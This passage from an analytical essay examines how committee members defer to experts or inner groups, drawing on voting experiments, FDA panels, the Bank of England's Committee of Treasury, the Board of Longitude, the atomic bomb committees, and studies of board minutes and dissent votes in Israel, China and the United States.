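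Halving or eliminating deliberation time generally made recommendations much less accurate. Members had already received the research materials before the meeting, so deliberation helped because they could question the people who knew most. If the same holds for the dam board, the twelve directors would still need to question the engineer even if they received the inspection reports a month early.

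Canen and Iaryczower estimate that seven of the fifteen committees give the right recommendation more than 80% of the time, and that four do so less than half the time. The four weak committees did worse because they cared much more about avoiding one kind of mistake, not because they had worse information. They were very good at approving safe and effective products and poor at rejecting bad ones, or the reverse. More expertise would not fix that. Replacing members with government scientists or researchers from leading institutions and making it easier to end the discussion each helped in some cases but not in others.

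These accuracy figures come from the model, since nobody directly observes whether a product deserved approval. The model also assumes that all new information comes from the presenters and that members have no private information. In the *Management Science* study, much of the benefit comes from members drawing out what their colleagues know. If that study is right, Canen and Iaryczower's model leaves out part of the benefit of deliberation.

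### From laboratories and panels to boards

Members of the laboratory groups were anonymous and had no careers to protect or chair to please, but they still deferred too much. This shows that excessive deference doesn't require fear or politeness. Boardrooms add both, which should make excessive deference more common there. But directors can ask an expert to explain her reasoning, which participants in the voting experiments could not do.

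Participants usually also knew exactly how accurate everybody was, which directors never do. The online experiment by Campbell and co-authors suggests that people don't defer less when they are unsure who the experts are.

The mistakes were most frequent when the expert knew only a little more than the others. The engineer probably knows far more than the twelve about whether a spillway will hold, and the experiments give them little reason to stop deferring to her on that question. But they may know nearly as much as she does about what customers will pay or how much the company can borrow. If they defer on those questions too, because the subject is still officially the dam, they make the same mistake as Morton and Tyran's groups.

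None of these experiments tests a standing seat for experts. Morton and Tyran kept their groups together but chose the expert at random in each round, so members could not build up a record as experts or get used to following a particular person. The experts in the voting experiments also did not meet beforehand to agree on a recommendation.

The FDA's panels differ from the dam board in other ways. They advise the agency, which makes the decision. It usually follows their advice, in 97% of cases when the panel is unanimous and 82% when a majority agrees, but a member who votes no doesn't have to block a colleague's project. Most members hold medical degrees or doctorates, and all receive the same briefing papers, so they resemble the three dam experts more than the other twelve directors.

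The reform would therefore be less useful if the dam board copied it. Simultaneous voting works by hiding the experts' votes until everyone else has voted, but the twelve have already read the recommendation, so they know how the three will vote even if everyone votes at once. The board would instead have to hear from the twelve before they read the recommendation, while the campsite owner still has a reason to mention August.

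## Three historical committees: the Bank of England, the Board of Longitude and the atomic bomb

The laboratory groups had no permanent experts and held no private meetings before they voted. The Bank of England had both for almost three centuries, and the eighteenth-century Board of Longitude, which judged ways of finding longitude at sea, may have had both too. The American committees on the atomic bomb lasted only about four years, but the same few men sat on most of them. All three cases left enough records to apply the five tests to named people and dated decisions, though the results are incomplete.

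### How directors joined the Committee of Treasury

The Bank of England's board, which is called the Court, had 26 members from 1694 until the government nationalised the Bank in 1946: a Governor, a Deputy Governor and 24 directors. In 1694 the Court appointed a committee "to attend the Lords of the Treasury", which was known as the Committee of Treasury by 1764. According to the Bank's guide to the archive, *Committee of Treasury Minutes 1779-1991*, the most senior directors sat on the committee and often discussed important matters in more detail than the Court did. No minutes survive from before 1779, so little is known about the committee's first 85 years.

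*The Court of the Bank of England* (Lees and Footman, 2014) reprints the journalist Walter Bagehot's account of the Court from *Lombard Street* (1873). According to Bagehot, the Court chose its own new members and deliberately picked young men from old London firms. The offices of Deputy Governor and Governor rotated by seniority, so a director waited about twenty years for his turn, served two years in each office and then became an ordinary director again. Elsewhere in *Lombard Street*, Bagehot explains that the directors who had already been Governor made up the Committee of Treasury, and that he knew of no precise description of its powers.

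A man could then stay for decades. *The Court of directors of the Bank of England* (Walsh, Salib and Anson, 2026) gives the example of Thomson Hankey, who joined the Court in 1835, finished as Governor in 1853 and remained a director until he died in 1893, aged 88. A merchant who joined in 1880 would have had a colleague with 45 years' experience. The paper calls the Court's experience "immense (if perhaps narrow)". If it was narrow, the directors might have shared the same mistakes, which was also the worry with the three dam experts.

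The Committee of Treasury did not run the Bank. An internal memorandum of 1894 called the Governor "supreme over every department". He was supposed to consult the committee when there was time, and to tell the Court whatever he thought it should know. So he controlled what everybody else learned, and the committee heard from him before the Court did.

This arrangement probably worked best when Governors left after two years. A Governor who will soon be an ordinary member of the committee has good reason to keep it informed. Lord Cunliffe stayed for seven years because of the First World War, and upset the Court. In 1917 a committee under Lord Revelstoke proposed reforms, which the Bank adopted after Cunliffe had left. One reform required the Governor to consult the Committee of Treasury on all important matters. This protected the inner group from the Governor but gave the other directors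 no similar right.

By the 1960s the Court elected the committee every March. Court minutes from the Bank of England (1969) list five directors elected that year to serve with the two Governors. Only one of them, Sir Maurice Laing, was still a member in 1974, so these seats were much less permanent than Hankey's.

### Who knew about the Bank Rate rise of 1957

Formally, the Court set Bank Rate, the Bank's official interest rate. In October 1957, a Treasury minister told MPs that the Court decided the rate "normally at its weekly meeting on Thursday morning" (Hansard, 1957). Croot (1960), in *The Old Lady*, described how a man left the Court's table just before noon every Thursday, opened one of a pair of doors and told the officials waiting on the other side what the rate would be, usually with the words "No change."

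The decision that interested MPs was the rise in Bank Rate on 19 September 1957, by two percentage points to 7%. Chapman (2015), in *The decision making process in British government*, reconstructed it from the evidence that witnesses gave to a public inquiry. The Court was legally responsible for the rise, but the Bank and the Treasury had consulted for six weeks before it was announced, a process Chapman compares to a formal dance. A director who objected that day would have been challenging an agreement that the Bank and the government had already reached.

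The inquiry, known as the Bank Rate Tribunal, began because of rumours that somebody had leaked the decision. Two part-time directors, Lord Kindersley and W. J. Keswick, had links to firms that sold government bonds before the rise. The Tribunal examined more than 130 witnesses and cleared everyone. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes the directors as completely vindicated. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1958), R. A. Butler, the Home Secretary, reviewed the verdicts, including the finding of "no justification for any allegations" against the part-time directors.

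Clearing the directors of misusing information did not establish who had it. Part-time directors must have received some advance notice of policy changes, because Walsh and colleagues report that the Bank stopped giving it to them in 1959. But neither Walsh and colleagues' history nor Butler's list of verdicts establishes which directors knew about the 1957 rise, or on what day they found out. The witnesses' evidence is the obvious place to look for those details.

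MPs had trouble finding out even who was on the inner committee. In January 1958 Harold Wilson, who was leading the Opposition's attack, asked the Chancellor for the names. The Chancellor replied that the choice of members was "a domestic matter for the Bank of England" (Hansard, 1958), and told Wilson to look up answer 7676 in the Tribunal's proceedings.

Wilson's party also wanted the government to deal with what its motion in Hansard (1958) called the conflict between part-time directors' "public duties and private responsibilities". The Bank responded in 1959 by telling these directors less. From then on, the Governor could settle a rate change with the Chancellor and report it to the Court the same day. This made leaks less likely, but it also made independent judgement much harder, because directors who first heard of a change on the morning of the vote had little time to study it.

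### Wednesday's committee and Thursday's Court

The Committee of Treasury usually met on Wednesdays and the Court on Thursdays, so their minutes show how the Court treated the committee's proposals the next day. On eleven Thursdays between January and March 1969, the Court heard 19 minutes from the committee and approved them all. The same phrase, "read and approved", appears in other Court minutes (Bank of England, 1970; Bank of England, 1973).

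Eleven of the 19 minutes concerned staff pensions and allowances. Others covered appointments, the opening of two accounts and one person's power to sign documents. Even a board that was not deferential would approve these, so the Court's approval of all 19 is little evidence of how it treated difficult questions.

Bank Rate is a better test. At the first twelve meetings of 1969 the Governor or his deputy proposed no change eleven times and a rise once, and the Court agreed each time. On 20 February the Governor warned the Court that a rise might be hard to avoid if bank lending did not fall. A week later he reported that lending had moved further from its target. Under a standing authority the Court had granted in November 1959, he had already proposed a rise from 7% to 8% to the Chancellor, who had approved it. The Court then "authorised the change". The directors had therefore delegated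 the negotiation but kept the vote. They had heard the argument for a rise a week earlier but apparently did not learn of the decision before the meeting.

The Court's minutes for 2 January 1969 come close to recording an admission of deference. The Governor spoke about the awkward position of outside directors, who "could not always have a detailed knowledge of the Bank's affairs". The members present accepted this and still assured him of their full support for the way the Bank was carrying out its duties as adviser to the government.

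The committee's minutes leave out a good deal. In September 1974 the Bank's Secretary explained in the minute book, "particularly for future historians", that every Wednesday the Governor reviewed the markets for the committee in at least as much detail as he would for the Court the next day. The minutes recorded these reviews only when they led to an especially important discussion or to a recommendation, for example on interest rates. So the committee could apparently still help to prepare a rate change fifteen years after the Bank had stopped giving part-time directors advance notice of such changes. It is unclear how the two practices fitted together.

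On some of the largest matters, the committee was itself only told what others had done. In the winter of 1973–74, depositors were pulling their money out of small lenders known as fringe banks. According to the minutes for 2 January (Bank of England, 1974), the Governor told the committee that the Bank had underwritten up to £2 million of lending to one of them, Cedar Holdings, and had taken on 10% of the cost and risk of a general rescue. These arrangements were already in force, "and the Committee were content". Similarly, in August 1939, just before the war, the Governor informed the committee about long conversations that he and his deputy had held in Whitehall, according to the discussion of Bank Rate in a history of the war years in the Bank of England's archive.

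The Court was brought in even later when the Bank was rescuing the Burmah Oil Company in January 1975. Minutes from the Bank of England (1975) show that the committee discussed Burmah's difficulties on the 15th. On the 22nd, the committee learned that the Bank's guarantees would go to the Court the next day "for sealing", and it discussed what should happen to any profit on Burmah's shares in British Petroleum. By the 23rd the documents needed only the Bank's seal, though the Court may still have had a full discussion that day.

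The committee could also decide what the Court voted on. In March 1975 the Governor said he had always sought the Court's authority to print certain very large "notes", which the Bank used only for internal accounts, but thought it unnecessary to keep doing so. The three others present, including the Deputy Governor, agreed. The matter was trivial and the decision was probably sensible, but four people had removed an item from the Court's agenda without consulting it.

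However, the Court did not always approve what reached it. An excerpt from the committee's minutes in the Bank of England's archive records that the Court once sent back proposals on staff pensions, a subject the committee had dealt with only the day before. The staff committee responsible had to revise the proposals before they went forward again.

Walsh and colleagues quote Robin Leigh-Pemberton, Governor from 1983 to 1993, as saying that he consulted the directors on difficult policy questions and did not proceed if he sensed that the Court was uncertain or opposed. A Governor has an obvious interest in describing his board as important, and Sir David Lees, a director in the 1990s, remembered giving opinions on industry for an hour or two before "a good lunch". But if Leigh-Pemberton was right, some proposals were dropped before a vote, and a count of rejections would miss them.

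The last two tests produce almost no evidence. The minutes from the early months of 1974 and 1975 record that the committee "agreed", "concurred" or was "content", and they name nobody who disagreed. So they can't show whether a director voted against his own view, or how the Court behaved when its senior members split, though private diaries might.

### From an inner committee to the Monetary Policy Committee

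The Bank's own publications seem to give different dates for the end of the Committee of Treasury. The archive guide puts it in February 1992. Lees and Footman write that long-serving directors continued to fill the committee, with a footnote saying "this continued until 1998". The earlier date is more likely because the guide gives the month, the series of minutes it lists ends in 1991, and Walsh and colleagues kept the sentence but dropped the footnote when they updated Lees and Footman's article in 2026.

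In 1993 a committee of MPs considered who should set interest rates if the government gave up the power. It thought that the Governor should not set them alone, and that the Court, the Bank's board of directors, was too large and varied and knew too little about monetary economics. It recommended a separate body of experts. The Bank of England Act 1998 accordingly established the Monetary Policy Committee, which today has nine voting members, including four outsiders appointed by the Chancellor.

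The Act delegated interest-rate decisions to an expert Monetary Policy Committee, so the Court no longer had to defer to a subgroup on them. The Court manages the Bank's affairs "other than the formulation of monetary policy". It reviews the committee's procedures but no longer approves rate changes that it had no part in making. The committee also publishes how each member voted, so outsiders can see when its members disagree, which they could never do with the Committee of Treasury.

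During the financial crisis, the Bank also used a small group in another part of its work. The Court set up a Transactions Committee to approve urgent and unusual deals, and it met eleven times between 2007 and 2009. After the Bank released the Court's minutes from those years, Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the MPs' Treasury Committee, concluded that the Bank "did not have a board worthy of the name".

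### The Board of Longitude

In 1714 Parliament offered large rewards for a way of finding longitude at sea and appointed Commissioners to judge the proposals. Many sat because of the office they held. The Astronomer Royal, the President of the Royal Society and professors from Oxford and Cambridge served alongside admirals and politicians. The number of Commissioners is uncertain, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* gives 22 and its *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779* gives 24.

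For a long time the Board of Longitude hardly existed as a body that could defer to a subgroup. The first recorded meeting took place in July 1737, when the Commissioners awarded £250 to the clockmaker John Harrison. They met irregularly until 1760 and at least once a year after that. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a standing board with regular meetings and a secretary emerged only between the early 1760s and 1773, largely because of arguments over how to test Harrison's fourth timekeeper and two rival schemes.

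Harrison wanted to solve the longitude problem with a clock. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at home can work out how far east or west he has sailed. The astronomers wanted to use the moon as the clock instead, by measuring its distance from known stars and looking up the corresponding time in tables. In 1755 and 1762 the Board received accurate lunar tables by the German mathematician Tobias Mayer. Nevil Maskelyne, who became Astronomer Royal in 1765, used them to produce a *Nautical Almanac* every year from 1767.

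Maskelyne was therefore judging a clock while he developed the method that competed with it. He tested Harrison's timekeeper at Greenwich in 1766–67 and reported unfavourably on it, and Harrison attacked him in print. The Board wanted Harrison to disclose how the timekeeper worked and to show that other people could make it. Harrison and his supporters accused the Commissioners of self-interest and lobbied Parliament. In 1773 Parliament, rather than the Board, granted him £8,750.

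The accusation had some basis, since Maskelyne's reputation was tied to the lunar method. The professors were trained in astronomy and mathematics and were likely to share his preference, so the Board could not rely on them to correct for it. But bias doesn't explain everything the Board did. The Commissioners had worked openly with Harrison for more than two decades and paid for much of his research. They had also refused to accept his first West Indies trial as conclusive in 1762, three years before Maskelyne joined them. A navy with hundreds of ships also had good reason to ask whether anyone else could build the timekeeper.

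Maskelyne attended about 150 meetings between 1765 and 1810, an average of more than three a year. His standing seat gave him an advantage over politicians, few of whom could have matched that record because they lost their seats on the Board when they lost their offices. But his attendance doesn't measure his influence, and it doesn't show how many admirals were present when he spoke or whether they had read anything beforehand.

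The minutes are a poor guide to Maskelyne's influence because he supplied so many of them. According to Cambridge Digital Library, the confirmed minutes often rest on one attendee's notes or later summaries, and while Maskelyne was Astronomer Royal, that attendee was in many cases Maskelyne. If an admiral objected to the experts and lost, one of those experts may have decided whether the minutes recorded the objection. Copyists later introduced errors. In 1858 George Airy, another Astronomer Royal, had the papers bound and may have influenced which minutes survive and how they appear.

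Maskelyne's private papers suggest that Commissioners held formal and informal meetings that the minutes omit. At most, this evidence shows that the experts had the opportunity to agree their decisions in advance. Proving that they did so would require something like a note of a private meeting that settled an award, followed by a confirmed minute granting it on the same terms. Neither of Cambridge Digital Library's accounts reports such a match. Baker and colleagues describe Maskelyne as a central figure in the Board, but he could also have been one by winning arguments in open meetings.

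The experts did split later. Joseph Banks, a botanist, sat on the Board as President of the Royal Society. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Managing, Communicating and Judging Longitude after Harrison, 1774–c. 1800*, find that Banks and Maskelyne each used the Board to advance his own interests and that they had major conflicts. In 1804 Banks published a protest against the Board's vote to reward the watchmaker Thomas Earnshaw, whose work Maskelyne had supported. The other Commissioners had evidently not followed Banks, perhaps because they judged Earnshaw's watches for themselves, or perhaps because they decided that an astronomer knew more about timekeeping than a botanist.

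### The committees behind the atomic bomb

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt on the prospects for an atomic bomb. Roosevelt limited discussion of policy to a Top Policy Group of six: himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, Bush, and James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard. Roosevelt never attended a meeting. Bush and Conant brought the plans and also sat in the group that approved them, so there was hardly any of the separation between proposing and ratifying that Fama and Jensen recommend.

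In May 1942 the project's leading scientists recommended pursuing every promising way of making bomb material at once. Bush and Conant endorsed the plan and sent it to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall, who approved it. On 17 June it went to Roosevelt, who wrote "OK" and his initials. The plan did not ask anyone to choose between technologies, which a vice president and a general could hardly have done. The men who approved it had to judge only whether the bomb was worth the money and the diversion of effort from the rest of the war, and they may well have agreed with the scientists about that rather than deferred to them.

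General Leslie Groves took charge of the project that September. Stimson had a larger supervisory committee in mind, but Groves objected that it would be unwieldy and successfully argued for three members. The Military Policy Committee consisted of Bush (with Conant as his alternate), one general and one admiral, and Groves sat in on its meetings. Three people can act quickly and keep a secret, which mattered in 1942, but Groves had chosen the size of the committee that supervised him. He still held much the same view of oversight in July 1945, when he argued that the administrator of a future atomic energy commission should not need the commission's approval for individual decisions.

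In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on atomic energy after the war. Its eight members were Stimson, his aide George Harrison, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, James Byrnes for President Truman, Ralph Bard for the Navy and William Clayton for the State Department. A Scientific Panel of four physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised the committee.

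The committee discussed how to use the bomb on 31 May, with the Scientific Panel present. On 1 June it adopted Byrnes's proposal to recommend that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without warning. Byrnes told Truman the same day. On 16 June the panel reported that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and on 21 June the committee reaffirmed its advice.

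The order of events fits poorly with the idea that laymen were following physicists. The Interim Committee adopted its recommendation on 1 June, two weeks before the panel's written report, and a politician had proposed it. Preparations were also far advanced by then, as officers and scientists on a separate Target Committee had been choosing cities since April. Much had already been settled, mostly outside the Interim Committee and partly by non-members.

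Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had gone along with the recommendation. On 27 June he wrote a memorandum arguing that Japan should have two or three days' warning, and said he had felt this way since he first had contact with the project. If that is accurate, he approved advice he already disagreed with, which is the most direct evidence of deference in the three cases.

Bard's case is an uncertain example of deference to expertise. He described his earlier feelings only after the vote, and people do not always remember their own doubts accurately. It is also unclear whose knowledge he would have been deferring to. Whether to warn Japan was a moral and diplomatic question as much as a technical one, and Byrnes spoke for the President, so Bard may have been yielding to rank rather than expertise. By waiting until after the meetings to object, he also gave up his best chance of changing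 the result, since an objection during them might have led others to voice their doubts. He left the government a few days later, and the recommendation stood.

According to the notes of the Interim Committee (1945), only four members attended on 19 July: Bush, Conant, Karl Compton and Harrison. They considered a smaller matter, a memorandum that Bush had written in consultation with Conant. It asked the Scientific Panel to plan future research in detail, including how many people and how much money it would need. The four agreed to send it subject to "minor verbal changes". Bush and Conant, who had produced the text, made up half of the group approving it, and they were sending it to a panel of fellow scientists.

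The same notes give good reason not to call the committee a rubber stamp. Bush and Conant also brought a tentative proposal for international control of atomic energy through the United Nations. With four members absent, they could probably have got it approved, but they agreed with the others to postpone it until after the Potsdam Conference, when the full committee could attend.

The meeting then turned to a draft law to create the atomic energy commission, and members were evidently willing to argue about a subject they thought they understood. Two lawyers, General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had written the draft, which reserved four of the commission's nine seats for Army and Navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall defended strong military representation, partly because he thought Congress would act faster if the bill included it. Harrison suggested relying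 on a separate military board and letting the President transfer the whole field to the armed forces in wartime. Groves offered another version. The committee also made many other changes, including to the draft's controls on university research, and sent it back for rewriting.

### What the three cases share and where they differ

In all three cases, the people who stayed longest had a great advantage over those who came and went. Hankey outlasted his colleagues by waiting his turn, and Maskelyne by holding a post for life. Bush and Conant moved together from one committee to the next, so each new committee had two members who already knew what the previous ones had decided. An organisation that keeps creating new committees to get fresh judgement may therefore get less of it than the membership lists suggest.

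Agreement in advance is well documented at the Bank and plausible but unproven at the Board of Longitude, while the evidence from the atomic committees is mixed. At the Bank, the obvious inner group, the Committee of Treasury, often did not make the decision. It heard about rescues that were already under way, and the Governor settled the 1969 rate rise with the Chancellor. Military planners were likewise already choosing targets when the Interim Committee began its work. The meeting that settled a matter may therefore have taken place one level above the most prominent committee.

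Secrecy widened the gap in knowledge at the Bank and in the bomb project, though both had good reasons for it. Advance news of a rate rise could make a director's firm a fortune, and news of the bomb could have helped an enemy. The Board of Longitude had much less to hide, so an opponent like Harrison could publish his complaints, find allies and take his case to Parliament, which did not have to accept the astronomers' opinion. Bard knew at least as much about his committee's decision as Harrison did about the Board's, but he could show his objection only to the few officials who were allowed to read it.

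## Corporate boards measured through minutes, votes and committee structure

Three historical committees can show how deference works but are too few to show how common it is. Company boards are numerous enough to study statistically, and researchers have quantified what directors said in meetings, how they voted and how much of their work they did in committees.

A listed company's board usually has an audit committee to check the accounts, a pay committee to deal with what executives earn, and a nomination committee to look for new directors. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the accompanying stock exchange rules reserve these jobs for directors independent of management. According to BusinessThink's *Do board committees hinder decision-making?*, committees mostly make recommendations, and the full board keeps collective responsibility for the decision. The largest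 matters tend to return to the full board. Israeli law, for instance, requires the boards of government companies to set the budget, discuss the financial reports, determine the long-term programme and choose the chief executive.

Managers or a committee may already have removed the bad proposals before the full board votes, so a yes vote can reflect good screening as well as deference or fear.

### The minutes of eleven Israeli companies

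*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses minutes that record what each person said. The minutes cover one year, usually 2008, at each of eleven Israeli companies, nine of which the government owned outright. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Of those items, 1,422 ended in a decision and the rest were updates.

The table gives the results for boards and committees together. The last column covers updates as well as decisions.

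| Subject | Decisions | Departed from chief executive's proposal | Vote not unanimous | Directors asked for more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and contracts | 354 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Business | 192 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 11% |
| Finance | 221 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Staff and benefits | 308 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 9% |
| Formalities | 347 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| All | 1,422 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11% |

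The paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate at which boards disagreed with the chief executive, but this is actually the share of votes that were split, with each company weighted equally. Excluding formalities, such as approving the last meeting's minutes, raises the rate of disagreement with the chief executive only to about 3%. In 99% of decisions, the directors were presented with only one option.

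Apart from formalities, directors departed from the chief executive's proposal least often on business matters, where managers probably know most. They also made few business decisions, since two thirds of the business items were updates. One chief executive who had to find a new strategic partner for his company kept the board informed about the candidates, chose one himself and told the directors. Two meetings later, he asked them to approve the legal papers.

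The directors were more active before they voted. They asked for more information on 11% of items, and on 9.3% they amended a proposal or helped work out a new one. Both figures are about 8% if each company counts equally. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted at least partly against the chief executive. Requests for information ranged from 1% of items at one company to 21% at another.

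A vote to approve a plan doesn't show whether directors agreed with management or deferred to it. Two companies asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans. At the first, a director asked what the replacements would cost. The chief executive gave a total without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the second, the directors received a detailed breakdown and still wanted to know which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire from. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after they had the answers. Both boards voted in line with management, but the first seems to have deferred and the second to have agreed.

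Two other boards thought the annual budget was much too large. One made its chief executive write a smaller budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved his budget. They had formed their own view and gave it up under pressure, so they submitted to him rather than deferring to his knowledge.

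Fear of losing a seat is a weaker explanation for most of the other votes. Government ministers appointed these directors, and reappointment did not depend on their own or the company's performance. The fee was only $185 to $350 a meeting. A chief executive therefore had little to threaten them with, although they may also have had little reason to study the board papers when so little was at stake for them.

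The minutes also contain some direct evidence of directors voting against their own views. Directors often disagreed during the discussion, and in many cases those in the minority voted with the majority without being fully convinced. They were deferring to the larger group, which did not necessarily know more.

At one company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about assumptions that would greatly change its financial reports, and the board had to choose between two sets. The directors at first refused, and told the parties to agree on one set and bring it back for approval. They chose only after the dispute had gone on for several months. A board that defers to experts might behave this way when its experts disagree, though the question may simply have been hard.

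These boards had power even though they approved nearly everything. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year. The board had forced at least two of the departures that could have looked voluntary to the public. In one case, which a count of votes against proposals would have missed, the directors agreed among themselves that the chief executive should go, and some of them told him so several times until he found another job.

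### Committee decisions at the full board

In 58 cases, the full board ratified a committee's decision after only a brief presentation. The directors asked for no further information on these decisions and took the initiative on one. This partly reflects how Schwartz-Ziv sorted the items. If a board discussed a committee's decision again, she classified it by subject instead of counting it as a ratification. The 58 cases are therefore weaker evidence of deference to committees, because they exclude the decisions that boards reopened and can't show how common those were.

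Across all the items, after controlling for attendance and the directors' backgrounds, the odds that directors asked for more information were about 72% lower at full board meetings than in committees, and the odds that they departed from the chief executive's proposal were about 77% lower. Much of the questioning evidently took place in the smaller groups.

This is consistent with the board deferring to committees, but also with committees screening proposals well, since the board has less to object to once a committee has corrected a proposal. The comparison also does not adjust for differences in subject. Supervisory matters, such as audits and staff benefits, made up 79% of committee items and 60% of full board items.

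With each extra director at a meeting, the odds that the board would depart from the chief executive's proposal rose by 18% to 28%, depending on the statistical model. The theory of free-riding would not predict this increase. Perhaps each member of a large board reads less, but someone is more likely to object when more directors attend.

There were more requests, initiatives and objections at meetings where directors had more executive experience, and fewer where a larger share of the directors were outsiders. We would expect this if people who know less about running a company defer more. But the sample is only eleven companies, and experienced directors may sit on boards that have more to argue about. The minutes also leave out conversations between meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach believe most of the work happened in the boardroom, but we can't confirm that from the minutes alone.

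### Who votes no in China

Since 2004, Chinese regulators have made listed companies disclose how their independent directors vote. These directors have no material business ties to the company, make up at least a third of its board and may serve at most two three-year terms. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) collected the votes from annual reports for 2004 to 2012 and found 859 proposals, at 609 meetings, on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained.

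Independent directors dissented at an estimated 0.6% of board meetings. Meetings averaged 3.6 proposals in one survey, so these directors dissented on roughly one proposal in 400. Only 5.9% of them ever dissented in the nine years. Dissenters usually acted alone, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed.

Jiang and colleagues studied who dissents by taking the 721 proposals on which the independent directors split and comparing those who voted no or abstained with those who voted yes. Differences between companies or proposals can't explain the results, because each comparison is between directors on the same board voting on the same proposal.

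Directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second, who could not be reappointed. Second-term directors also know the company better, which might make them more confident, but the difference remained after controlling for years of experience as a director in the industry, which had no significant effect of its own. The wish to keep a seat therefore probably explains more of the difference than knowledge does.

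Directors dissented more if they were younger, were mentioned more often in newspapers or held more board seats elsewhere. Lawyers' odds of dissenting were almost twice those of a comparison group that included consultants, engineers and retirees. The chief executives and chairs of other companies were the least likely to dissent, although they presumably understand an investment plan at least as well as lawyers do. They may have seen merit in the proposals that the lawyers missed, or sympathised with a fellow executive. Directors who shared a home town, university, former employer or military unit with the company's leaders also dissented less.

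Ma and Khanna's *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* studied the same country and found that dissenters usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly. Jiang and colleagues say it relies on joint statements by a board's independent directors, so it can't compare individual directors as their own study does.

In the published version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Ma and Khanna found that directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left the board. These directors may no longer have felt obliged to the chair, or they may have lost a colleague whose judgement they trusted. Dissent was also more likely in the 60 days before a chair left. A weakening sense of obligation can explain this earlier increase, but lost expertise can't, because the chair was still on the board. However, some chairs may leave because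 of the same troubles that provoke dissent.

Another Chinese study, *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* in *Management Science*, finds that independent directors vote against management more often after regulators punish someone in their network of board colleagues for negligence. The effect lasts, and a working paper by Ding and others reports that it is stronger when the two directors share a profession or gender. A director learns little about her own company's proposals from a penalty at another company, so some directors must have been approving proposals that they would have questioned or opposed if they had felt more at risk. Others may have started voting no to protect themselves.

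### The price of dissent

Independent directors had some reason to fear reprisals. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of the others. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of their colleagues. Among directors on the same board, dissent roughly doubled the odds of an early departure, and the risk fell mainly on younger and less well-known directors. Dissenters did not lose their seats on other boards unusually often, so they were probably not just retiring from directorships.

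Dissent also had benefits. Over the next three years, dissenters gained on average 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board did. When regulators punished a company, dissent reduced an independent director's chance of a personal penalty from about 44% to 31%, though the evidence for this is statistically weaker. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found instead that vigilant directors tended to lose more directorships and received no long-run reward, possibly because Chinese companies prefer lax monitors.

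A public "no" vote could also hurt the company. Share prices fell by about 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement, and according to Jiang and colleagues, dissent almost always led to a regulatory investigation. Managers therefore had good reason to drop or amend a proposal if they knew a director would oppose it.

The researchers found that, in split votes, first-term directors dissented less than second-term ones. This difference disappeared when the comparison also included similar companies where nobody had dissented. The researchers think managers bring fewer dubious proposals to boards whose directors are ready to object.

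Comparing directors' votes on the same proposal separates a director's incentives from the quality of the proposal, which isn't possible with the Israeli minutes. But this works only where directors split, so although the results show that fear and obligation kept some people quiet during disputes, they don't explain why nobody objected at the other 99.4% of meetings.

### Committees without insiders

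Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, studied board committees at American companies. They used software to extract information about meetings from proxy statements, the documents companies send shareholders before a vote. Their 2016 working paper covers more than 30,000 company-years between 1996 and 2010. Committees made up entirely of outside directors accounted for 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% in 2010.

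The total number of committee meetings nearly doubled around the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, from about 11 to 20 a year in the working paper. It rose almost as much at companies whose boards already had the structure the new rules required. A study that checked only whether a company had the required committees would have missed most of this change.

A committee of outsiders has authority over its subject but, unlike the dam board's three experts, may know less about it than the executives do. Executives can still attend by invitation. Drawing on Aghion and Tirole, Adams and colleagues argue that an executive without a vote on the committee has more reason to withhold or slant information, because he can still influence the decision that way. The outsiders may then have to defer to the managers they are supposed to check.

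To test whether outside directors knew less, the researchers looked at directors' purchases of their own companies' shares. Someone who knows that good news is coming can buy before the price rises. When a board did more of its work in outsider-only committees, the market reacted less favourably to outside directors' purchases, and those purchases earned lower returns over the next six months. In the working paper, purchases by inside directors showed the opposite pattern. This strengthens the argument because a general decline in the company's prospects should have hurt both groups. Share purchases are still an indirect measure of what directors knew, since directors also buy shares to show confidence in the company.

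The companies' decisions seemed to suffer too. A one-standard-deviation increase in committee activity was associated with a 0.72% weaker market reaction when a company announced an acquisition. Adams and colleagues also estimate that the increase in committee activity around the reforms reduced Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, by 2.49% when they measure activity by meetings and by 0.45% when they measure it by the duties that companies say their committees have. Because these estimates differ so much, the size of the loss is much less certain than its direction.

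### Why companies with more committees are different

Whether a company sets up a committee depends on its circumstances. Boards are more likely to form a special committee for a merger when some members have a conflict of interest, and less likely when the decision depends on what insiders know. A company may likewise set up a cyber-security committee after a break-in, or a risk committee after a large loss. Companies with such committees could therefore have worse records than others even if every committee helped.

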